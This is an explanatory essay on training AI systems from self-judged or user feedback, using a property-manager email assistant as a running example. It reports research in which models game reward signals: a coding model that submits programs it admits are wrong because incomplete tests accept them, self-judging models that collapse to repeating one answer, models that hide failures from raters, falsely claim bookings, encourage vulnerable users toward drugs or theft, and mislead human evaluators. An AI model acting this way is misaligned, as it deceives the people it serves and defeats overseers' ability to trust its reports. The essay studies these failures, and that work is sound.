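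The control experiment points to a more basic problem: judges do badly on questions they can't answer, whoever wrote the answers. Hiding the author's name or rewording the text so the model doesn't recognise it won't solve this. Using a judge that can answer the question is more likely to help. Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length before judging. When Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control, it helped some models, but the Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more.

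### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model can also judge its answers by how often it gives them, without reading its work. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a maths model solve each problem 32 times and, instead of using an answer key, treated its most common answer as correct. In reinforcement learning, every solution with that answer got a reward of 1 and the rest got 0.

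Voting works when right solutions agree with each other and wrong ones don't. If 12 of the 32 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 are scattered over many wrong ones, the right answer wins even though most of the solutions are wrong. But if 15 of those 20 make the same mistake, their wrong answer wins by 15 to 12, and training makes it more common.

At first, the method worked well. The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't seen. Its accuracy peaked at about double that of the starting model. With two of the training sets, it matched a model trained with the real answers.

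The third and hardest set contained about 17,000 problems. The self-trained model's accuracy on new problems rose as quickly as that of a model trained with real answers until somewhere between 400 and 600 training steps, then collapsed. The model trained with real answers kept improving slowly. Just as the self-trained model's accuracy fell, its reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. It had begun to write what looked like random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

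Ending every solution with the same number earns the highest possible reward, because all 32 solutions then agree with the majority, whatever the problem was. Agreement was a useful sign of correctness only while the model worked on each problem separately. Something similar happened on an easier set of problems when the researchers trained the model for more than two passes through it.

The researchers tried several repairs. In one, the starting model voted on the answers once, before training, and those answers then stayed fixed. With this frozen judge, training was much more stable and the results were about as good. The fixed answers contained errors, but the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the vote.

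They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, judged by how strongly the starting model's solutions agreed. This delayed the collapse for at least three passes, and accuracy came close to that of training on the whole set with real answers. Another fix is to stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers, but this requires some outside checking.

It isn't obvious how to use this method for the manager's emails, because two good emails can differ in almost every sentence, while two maths solutions agree if they end in the same number. The assistant could check whether its drafts agree on particular facts, such as who pays for a repair. But if it has misread the lease, the drafts may all name the wrong person.

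### Correct, or likely to be accepted?

A model in training could learn that an answer is wrong and that the judge will accept it anyway. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this in models that learned to write computer programs. The judge was an incomplete set of automatic tests with three known loopholes. For example, a program could return an object designed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with. The researchers used a complete set of tests, which they kept out of training, to check whether the programs were actually correct.

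At intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the replies. People who checked a sample agreed with the scores 92 per cent of the time.

In the main experiments, a model of 14 billion parameters began to assess correctness at around step 27, to predict the test results at around step 47 and to explain the loopholes at around step 103. It didn't start cheating regularly until about step 164. The researchers counted a program as cheating if it passed at least 80 per cent of the incomplete tests but less than 10 per cent of the complete ones.

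The model's reasoning about programs that cheated also changed. At step 40, it treated 82 per cent of them as correct. By step 200, it treated only 14 per cent as correct and acknowledged that 74 per cent were wrong. In one case late in training, it wrote that its program did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it, then submitted it. So this model did come to distinguish between a program that was correct and one that would be accepted, and it used acceptance to decide what to submit.

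Better tests nearly stopped the cheating but did not remove what the model had learned about the loopholes. At about step 180, when 40 per cent of the model's programs cheated, the researchers switched a copy of it to the complete tests. The copy's rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but it could still explain the loopholes about as well as before. When the researchers switched it back to the incomplete tests, a quarter of its programs were cheating again within 22 steps.

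This judge was a set of tests, so the results don't transfer directly to self-judging. The study also covers only programming, and only loopholes that the researchers already knew about. Still, the model often identified its failures when asked, which is mildly encouraging. Those replies earned no reward, so training put no direct pressure on it to call a bad program good.

Self-judging removes that protection, because the model's opinion of its answer becomes the reward. Training can then raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the model rate them more generously. Beigi and colleagues didn't test this case, but their results suggest keeping some of a model's judgments out of its training. For example, the email assistant could say whether a draft promises a date nobody has confirmed. If it says yes, the draft could go to the manager, with no effect on the reward.

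## What happens over weeks and months of self-judged learning?

Experiments with self-rewarding models usually stop after a few rounds, but an email assistant that trained every night would go through hundreds in its first year. Kongsilp tested nightly training in 127 runs lasting up to a year. Models that judged their own work improved for about a week, then lost most or all of their gains. Models that learned from users' reactions could also fail, sometimes after a single bad night.

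### A year in a simulated shop

Most of the runs used the simulated web shop and a model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Each night, the model trained on new lessons and repeated some recent ones from earlier nights. It was also tested regularly on 50 shopping tasks that it never trained on, and scored out of 100 on how well its purchases matched the requests.

Before training, the model scored about 13, mainly because it completed a purchase on only 19 per cent of the exam tasks. After two weeks of training on real successes, it bought something 99 per cent of the time, but the products matched the requests no better than before. So in these runs the model mostly learned, or unlearned, how to finish a purchase, and the results may not apply to subtler skills such as writing a tactful email.

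The first experiment compared four judges and a model that never trained, with five runs of each. (One of the self-judging runs crashed early.)

| Judge | What it used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give, with no risk of misreading it | 42 |
| Self-judging | The model's own steps and its purchase | 27 |
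| Self-judging, hearing the user | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| No training | – | 14 |

On day 7, the self-judging runs averaged 55, not far below the average of 62 for runs trained on the true outcome. By day 14, all nine self-judging runs, across both kinds, scored lower than they had on day 7. With so few runs, the remaining difference between self-judging and no training could be chance.

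Retries may explain part of the gap. When any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model got a second try, and successful retries became extra lessons and preference pairs. Kongsilp didn't test the true outcome with retries or self-judging without them.

To see whether the decline was temporary, Kongsilp let five models judge themselves for 365 days while hearing the user. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Three of the five finished at 0. In one run judged against the true outcome instead, the score stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week to the end of the year.

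New lessons might have been overwriting old ones, so Kongsilp also tried adapters designed to protect earlier learning. One slowed its learning every four days, and two others froze their old parts and added new ones. These designs and the original scored 46 to 53 on day 7 and 26 to 38 on day 14, so protecting old lessons didn't stop the decline.

### Thanks for trying

Kongsilp's frozen judge, which reads only the user's side of the conversation, did fairly well at first. With simulated users who reacted plainly to each result, four of five runs scored between 34 and 59 after two weeks, although none had learned from more than seven attempts.

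Kongsilp then made the simulated users more lifelike. Some complained politely, some settled for a poor product, and some gave up and left. One shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. A second version of the frozen judge gave this reaction the top score with 92 per cent confidence, and the failed attempt became a lesson.

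Three of the five runs learned from such attempts on the first night, between one and three each. By the next morning they scored 3 or less, and they never recovered. They had learned to stop buying, so nearly all their later attempts also failed, and failures made up at least 96 per cent of everything they learned from. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached by the runs trained on the true outcome.

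A third version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and scored the reaction only if they had. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints for approval, compared with 15.8 per cent for the second version. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59 per cent instead of 70. This test makes the new version look somewhat better than it is, because Kongsilp built that version after seeing the earlier failures, and the guide used to label its training data included an example almost identical to one of them.

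Four of the five runs with this stricter judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had learned from a single case of giving up on the first night and scored 0. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, while the runs trained on the true outcome stayed near 62. At most a tenth of the four runs' lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the runs trained on the true outcome.

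Too few lessons may not be the cause of the fade, because the runs with the first version of the judge had even fewer and kept their gains for the full two weeks they ran. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to see whether the same fade appears, but hasn't yet done so.

The first night gives the clearest evidence that wrong lessons do damage, because every run started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used some version of the frozen judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those scored 3 or less on day 14. Twelve of the other thirteen scored at least 28, and the one that scored lower never learned from anything.

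### When the customer can't see the result

Kongsilp wrote the simulated shoppers so that they always knew whether the model had bought the right thing. The customers in the next experiment often didn't know whether the assistant had done what they asked, just as the manager often doesn't know whether her email worked. The experiment used a customer-service test called τ²-bench, in which an assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. A larger language model played the customer. Kongsilp trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 30 days, with three runs for each combination of model and judge.

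The stricter judge correctly interpreted what the customers meant, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their flights and thanked it, believing it had done so, but the assistant hadn't completed the task. The judge gave the conversation full marks with 99 per cent confidence, and the assistant then learned from it. A judge that was better at reading reactions would have accepted the conversation too, because the customer's thanks were sincere.

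With these lessons, the larger model completed only 4 per cent of exam tasks, down from 23 per cent. It completed 2 per cent of airline tasks, which it had practised, down from 25 per cent. The smaller model's overall completion rate fell less, from 21 to 15 per cent.

Scores also fell after training on the true outcome. The larger model dropped from 23 to 13 per cent and the smaller one from 21 to 13, slightly below the smaller model trained on customers' thanks. With three runs in each group, the larger model's scores of 4 per cent after training on thanks and 13 per cent after training on the true outcome are too close to show that one judge was better overall. Kongsilp also ran no untrained models for comparison on this test, so each fall is measured only against the model's own starting score.

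### How errors compound

A judge with fixed standards can supply worse and worse lessons if the assistant's work gets worse. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed, *t* the share of successes that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The share of failures among the lessons is then

*f*(1 − *s*) / (*ts* + *f*(1 − *s*))

The top of the fraction counts the accepted failures, and the bottom counts everything the judge accepts. Suppose the email assistant's judge accepts 60 per cent of good drafts and 5 per cent of bad ones, so *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05. For every 1,000 drafts, it would accept these numbers:

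| Drafts that succeed | Good drafts accepted | Bad drafts accepted | Failures among the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 20 | 5% |
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 25% |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 43% |

If something makes the assistant worse, its next training examples contain more failures. Training on those can make it worse again, even though the judge is as accurate as before. Likewise, if the assistant improves, its next examples contain fewer failures, which can improve it further.

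The share of failures among the lessons depends on the ratio of *f* to *t*. If a judge halves both by abstaining more often, the assistant gets half as many lessons, and the same share of them are failures. In the customer-service test, before any training, the judge accepted 6 per cent of successful airline conversations and 30 per cent of failed ones. Even if half the conversations had succeeded, five-sixths of the lessons would have been failures. Some airline successes were refusals, and customers may be less likely to say thank you for those. These rates are rough because they come from only 34 acceptances across all types of task.

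The formula explains how a decline can speed up, but not why the self-judging runs began to decline when they did. They were doing best at the end of the first week, so an unchanged judge should have been giving them their cleanest lessons then. Perhaps training had made the model a more lenient judge, or perhaps the retries did some harm, but Kongsilp's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

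Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, those in which failures made up a larger share of the lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying produces only failures to learn from. Most of the correlation also comes from differences between judges. Among the self-judging runs alone, failures made up 17 to 47 per cent of the lessons, and this share only weakly predicted the final score.

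### What a model loses by training on its own work

A model can also lose skills even when every draft it trains on is good. Suppose 1 in 100 of the assistant's good drafts offers the tenant a choice of appointment times. If the assistant trains on 100 of them picked at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none offers a choice. That night's training then does nothing to preserve the habit, and the next day's drafts may contain it even less often. Kongsilp cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, who reported that models collapse when trained repeatedly on generated data.

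The customer-service runs trained on the true outcome may show a version of this problem. There were more than twice as many retail tasks as airline tasks to practise, but about three-quarters of the lessons were airline conversations because the models succeeded at those more often. The larger model improved from 28 to 35 per cent on airline tasks, but fell from 11 to 6 per cent on retail and from 32 to 10 per cent on telecom, which it never practised. The retail change is small enough to be chance, but telecom scores fell in all six runs, across both model sizes.

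An email assistant could narrow in the same way if most of its successes were routine replies about boilers and few were difficult letters about arrears. But training on one's own outputs doesn't always end in collapse. In the year-long shopping run judged by the true outcome, the model also learned only from its own attempts, and its score didn't fall. It had to stay good at only one kind of task, so the run is weak evidence about an assistant with many.

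### The person's standard moves too

People's standards also shift. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Each person first watched the dog make the trip twice, either badly, passably or well. On the third trip, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and people rated each step from −50 to 50.

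The first step of that trip was identical for everyone, but its average rating was 9.8 among people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen a passable one, and −10.8 among those who had seen a good one. The difference between the last two could be chance. People seemed to be rating the dog's improvement, much as Knox and Stone had suspected in their Tetris experiments.

This can be a sensible way to teach, because a trainer can praise a clumsy improvement, criticise the same behaviour once the learner can do better, and stop commenting on what it has mastered. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage function*, which is the value of an action minus the value expected from the learner's current behaviour. Suppose a draft is worth 6 points to the manager. If the assistant's drafts are usually worth 4, she gives this one +2, but if they are usually worth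 8, she gives it −2. If 6 is typical, she may not react.

A learner that treats such ratings as a fixed measure of quality can get worse when someone praises it. MacGlashan and colleagues used the TAMER method to train a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. Later the robot stayed still correctly and got a single reward. TAMER then lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove forward. Their own method, COACH, avoided this because any praise made the robot more likely to repeat the action. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH could still learn poorly from several kinds of feedback, including this kind, and proposed a variant that they proved would converge.

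People also change how they rate a system as they use it over months. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) put a program into a busy text-based chat community, where it could start word games, suggest topics or introduce people. Over five months, 254 users rewarded or punished it 3,171 times. The average reward fell, which would normally mean that the program was getting worse, even though it had correctly learned that the user who rated it most had a strong preference for one kind of word game.

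Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. Novelty mattered in this community, so people could tire of something they had once enjoyed. Users whose preferences the program had learned also gave it less feedback of either kind, since they no longer needed to correct it. The manager's silence in the third month might therefore mean the assistant is doing well, but a developer who tracked only her thumbs-ups would see a decline.

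Standards can also rise because better systems appear. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent.

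Individual voters also grew harsher over time, though the researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. Votes still grew harsher after the researchers adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, which may have become harder over time. People's preferences between models showed no trend in 2024. If people rate emails in a similar way, an old preference pair may stay accurate for longer than an old thumbs-up.

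Reading outputs can also change what people look for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals build automatic checks for a model that picked out names from tweets. Participants gave outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these ratings helped select the checks. Several wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of mistakes. Two at first rejected any output with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this change *criteria drift*.

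### When should the judge change?

When the manager's ratings change, a judge that updates to match them may be learning a better standard or only the effects of her tiredness. Suppose she used to approve long, apologetic replies, but began to prefer short ones after learning that tenants were missing the appointment time at the bottom. A judge that also comes to prefer short replies has updated correctly. But the developer can't tell from her ratings alone why they changed, and has to find out.

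Some changes in ratings don't reflect a new standard. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the first and second ratings. The average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. They estimated that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

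Zhang and colleagues also tuned a system to the first set of ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in how people rated the unchanged idea. That adjustment is uncertain because the change was small and noisy. Even so, a developer who tunes an assistant to one week of the manager's clicks may be fitting her mood that week. Asking her to rate some old drafts again would help separate a change in her standard from a change in the drafts, though the developer would need several ratings to rule out noise.

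It can be hard to tell whether a considered change to a standard is an improvement. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict for real tweets, or they may have settled for what the model could do. Keeping the old standard doesn't always reflect people's judgment better. One participant twice mentioned giving a thumbs-down to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria ever settle completely, and compare the problem to how judges in court keep refining a standard as new cases arrive.

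Once the manager stops reacting, a self-judging assistant has less reason to change its standard, because it learns nothing new about what she wants. It could still improve by learning about the world, for instance that tenants miss details at the end of a long email, but only if it has some source for that information. Asking other models to judge its work may not help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that chains of model judges can come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgment, for example by favouring fluency over accuracy. Three models could all approve a well-written four-paragraph reply that the manager would have cut to two lines.

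## Can a system raise its ratings by changing the person who gives them?

The manager's standard can also shift because of the assistant, whose drafts and comments she reads every day. An assistant trained on her ratings therefore has three ways to earn better ones. It can do better work, such as by checking the engineer's calendar before it promises a visit. It can make its work look better, such as by confidently promising a Thursday visit whether or not anyone is coming. Or it can change what she approves of, so that in March she approves a draft she would have rejected in January. A system with access to the stored ratings might also tamper with them directly.

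Suppose the assistant often doesn't know when the engineer is free. It could ask the manager to check the calendar, which interrupts her. Or it could draft a vague reply and add a note saying that experienced managers never commit to dates. She dislikes vague replies at first, but after a month of these notes she comes to agree. Her thumbs-ups per 100 drafts might look like this:

| What the assistant does | This month | Next month | Total |
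|---|---|---|---|
| Asks her to check the date | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Drafts a vague reply and tells her dates don't matter | 55 | 95 | 150 |

Training favours asking if it counts only this month's ratings, but favours vague replies if it counts the total. Each further month adds 25 to the vague replies' lead, even though they leave the tenants not knowing when the engineer is coming. The assistant doesn't need to plan this, because training reinforces whatever raises her ratings.

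The table follows an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). A system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. From the third step onwards, showing them earns a higher total rating than not showing them. Carroll and colleagues point out that some recommender systems are already trained on engagement added up over time. Chatbots have mostly been trained on ratings of single replies or short conversations, so there is more evidence about systems that make their work look better than about systems that slowly change their users.

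### When the rater sees only part of the work

A system can most easily make its work look better than it is when the rater can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who sees a partial record of what an assistant did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates what she believes happened. Given enough of her ratings, ordinary training finds the policy whose work looks best to her, which may not be the policy that does the best work.

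In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages, so that a failed installation leaves a clean log. A rater who takes a clean log as a good sign will rate it above a log that shows the error. They call this *deceptive inflation*. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the assistant puts too much effort into proving that it did well. They compare it to a PhD student who uses an entire weekly meeting to describe last week's work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

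Suppose the email assistant can book engineers itself, and the manager sees only its summary. A booked visit is worth 10 points to her. If the booking fails, an honest report is worth 3, because she can phone the engineer, and saying nothing is worth 0. When the summary doesn't mention the booking, she rates the summary at 10 points times her confidence that the booking worked. The assistant can also attach a full log to prove that a visit is booked, but reading it takes time she values at 3 points, which leaves 7.

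| Her confidence when the summary says nothing | What earns more after a failed booking | What earns more after a successful one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reporting it (3 against 2) | Attaching the log (7 against 2) |
| 50% | Saying nothing (5 against 3) | Attaching the log (7 against 5) |
| 80% | Saying nothing (8 against 3) | Saying nothing (8 against 7) |

The best assistant for her would report failures and not bother her with logs when all is well. But no level of confidence makes her rate that combination highest, because hiding failures raises the assistant's ratings when her confidence is above 30 per cent, and attaching logs raises them when it is below 70 per cent.

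Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the same events always produce the same record. If the policy that looks best to the rater is not the best one, it appears more valuable than the best policy but is worth less, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. Either the rater overrates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or she underrates it less because it gives up some value to provide proof, which is overjustification.

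A developer who knew exactly what the rater assumes could correct for it. In four small simulated tests, this correction produced the best policy three times, though one of those was luck. Ordinary training never produced it. But nobody knows exactly what the manager assumes about a booking the summary doesn't mention. Lang and colleagues also don't consider assistants that report their own results. If the email assistant writes "all confirmed" every day, the manager's confidence may rise from 20 to 80 per cent, and then hiding failures starts to raise its ratings.

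### Do people get worse at spotting mistakes?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human judgments makes wrong answers harder to catch. It used two models with 7 billion parameters, small and old by current standards. One read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

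For the stories, the researchers trained the model with two judges. One was trained on people's assessments of similar arguments, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience checked answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each story question and 10 minutes for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

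| Task | Change in approval | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judge trained on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, judge trained on general votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The models had learned to produce answers that looked better and were harder to judge. The story model's arguments for wrong answers included more convincing invented evidence and no longer contained contradictions. The other model's programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators thought of. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set, compared with 58 per cent for the program written before training. The evaluators spent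 as long on the later answers or slightly longer, so they hadn't become careless, and nothing in the experiment suggests that their standards had changed.

A later check of the code casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that training had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The judge that supplied the rewards was not given the story. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the judge couldn't tell whether it had, so the model could learn little except how to persuade.

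Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the judge, and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the judge's score rose, so the original pattern seems fragile.

The critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also found that training had cut short about 30 per cent of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that people with limited time can't check long texts either, and that many companies still have to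 cut their texts.

The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but this is weak evidence that well-run training would have the same effect. Still, a judge that never sees the story is much like a manager who never sees the calendar, and users are often in that position. In the re-run experiment, the model learned to answer correctly once the judge could check its answers.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

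Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on user feedback can reward misleading people. Carroll had already helped lead an experiment on this, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Each conversation lasted one or two exchanges. The researchers collected new conversations after each round of training and continued until the ratings stopped rising.

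They built four kinds of situation in which a bad reply could earn a good rating, and the model learned to give bad replies in all of them within a few rounds:

- Users with a strong urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone gave a thumbs-up for support. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to put them off the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
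- Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more of them tried it.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

Of these behaviours, only putting people off a trip and nudging them towards smoking changed what users wanted or did. The false booking confirmation made the work look better, and encouraging a theft gave the user what he already wanted. Williams and colleagues call the smoking set-up unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turns out well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model will exploit a user's existing weaknesses than that it will create new ones.

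Most people wouldn't give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first situation with a mix of users, most of whom rewarded only sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and treat the others properly. It told them apart by their background descriptions, some of which implied that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions contained no such hints.

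The other 98 per cent of users don't protect the vulnerable ones, because the model learns from their ratings only how to treat people like them. If the model can tell the groups apart, it gets the highest ratings by treating them differently. This behaviour is also hard to find. A developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as it had before training.

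As one of two remedies, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the drug and theft conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was more likely to miss. In the drug and political conversations, the filter recognised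 the finished model's harmful replies, but the model had learned to produce them from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

A model trained this way may be a poor judge of its own work. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it almost never decided against a harmful answer, and it usually explained that the answer was for the user's own good. When they asked afterwards, it defended harmful replies as harmless. These are impressions from reading the model's reasoning, not measurements. They are less encouraging than the results of Beigi and colleagues, whose model often admitted that its programs were wrong.

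All the users were simulated, and the models are now old. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but this was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two, so the study isn't evidence of slow manipulation over months. *CogManip* (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which turned to emotional control when told to steer users towards an option, prolong the conversation or increase their dependence. But the model was following instructions, so that result doesn't show what training on ratings would teach it.

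### Whose preferences should count?

If the assistant can change the manager's standard, the developer has to decide which version of it to train on. Carroll and colleagues set this out formally. Let θ stand for everything about a person that affects how she rates things, including her beliefs and her mood. At step *t*, she is in state θ*ₜ* and gives the assistant's action *aₜ* a rating of *R*(*aₜ*, θ*ₜ*). (Their full version also includes the state of the world.) The total is then

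*R*(*a*₀, θ₀) + *R*(*a*₁, θ₁) + *R*(*a*₂, θ₂) + …

An early action can raise the later terms of the sum by making better actions possible or by moving θ to a state in which she gives higher ratings, and both count as success when success is measured by the sum.

Using a single standard throughout doesn't settle which policy is better. By the manager's original standard, asking about dates gets 140 thumbs-ups over the two months and vague replies get 110. But suppose that after changing her mind, she finds the questions a nuisance and would approve only 40 such drafts a month. By her later standard, asking gets 80 and vague replies get 190. The two standards favour different policies, and the ratings can't show which standard to trust.

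Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a problem with each.

| Whose standard counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so any persuasion that works is worthwhile |
| Hers at the start | The system may hold her to views she has good reason to give up |
| The ones she would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
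| Hers at each moment, with no influence on how it develops | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her immediate reaction to each action | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan ahead |
| One that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every one she could come to hold, each of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing will pass |

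They think ordinary training on human feedback is closest to using the standard the person holds at the end. A rater scores a reply after reading all of it, so the reply can flatter or persuade her first.

Judging an assistant by a person's original standard can also lead it to change that person in ways they regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant urges him to write, and once he is a poet he hates it. By his original standard, the assistant should keep urging him to write for the rest of his life.

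### All advice changes people

One objection is that AI systems are often meant to influence people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a tutor or therapy chatbot would be useless if it didn't change people at all. Even an email assistant should be able to tell the manager when she is wrong.

Suppose the system tells her that tenants keep overlooking the appointment time at the end of her long replies, and starts to draft short ones. She finds them curt and approves 55 in 100. A month later, fewer tenants are phoning to ask when the engineer is coming, and she approves 95. The vague replies earned the same ratings. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, changing the story but not the numbers can make sinister influence welcome. A rule based only on ratings therefore can't distinguish good advice from manipulation.

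The two cases differ in how the assistant changed her mind. Tenants were missing the time, and she could check this in their messages. The claim that experienced managers never commit to dates is false, and it persuades her only as long as she doesn't ask one. But an assistant can also mislead with true statements by leaving things out, as the model did with the risks of smoking. So a better test than truth is whether she would still accept the change if she knew what the assistant had left out and that its ratings would rise once she agreed. She might well still accept the short replies, but she would probably be angry about the notes on dates.

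The last rule in the table is stricter. It requires that the manager prefer having the assistant to not having it, both by her old standard and by any new standard the assistant might lead her to adopt. Influence that passes this test is probably safe, but influence that fails it may still be good for her, since people are sometimes grateful for advice they would once have rejected. People have also been grateful for bad advice, so her later approval is not enough to show that the influence was good.

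Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. But people who advise a friend usually aren't trained on thousands of the friend's reactions. An assistant trained that way needs some limit on how much it can gain by changing the mind of the person rating it.

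## Does it help to seek approval for each action instead of for results?

One possible limit is to have the assistant ignore later ratings. The notes telling the manager that dates don't matter lost the assistant thumbs-ups at first and gained it more only in the second month. If the assistant had chosen each draft only for the rating that draft would get, it would have asked her to check the date.

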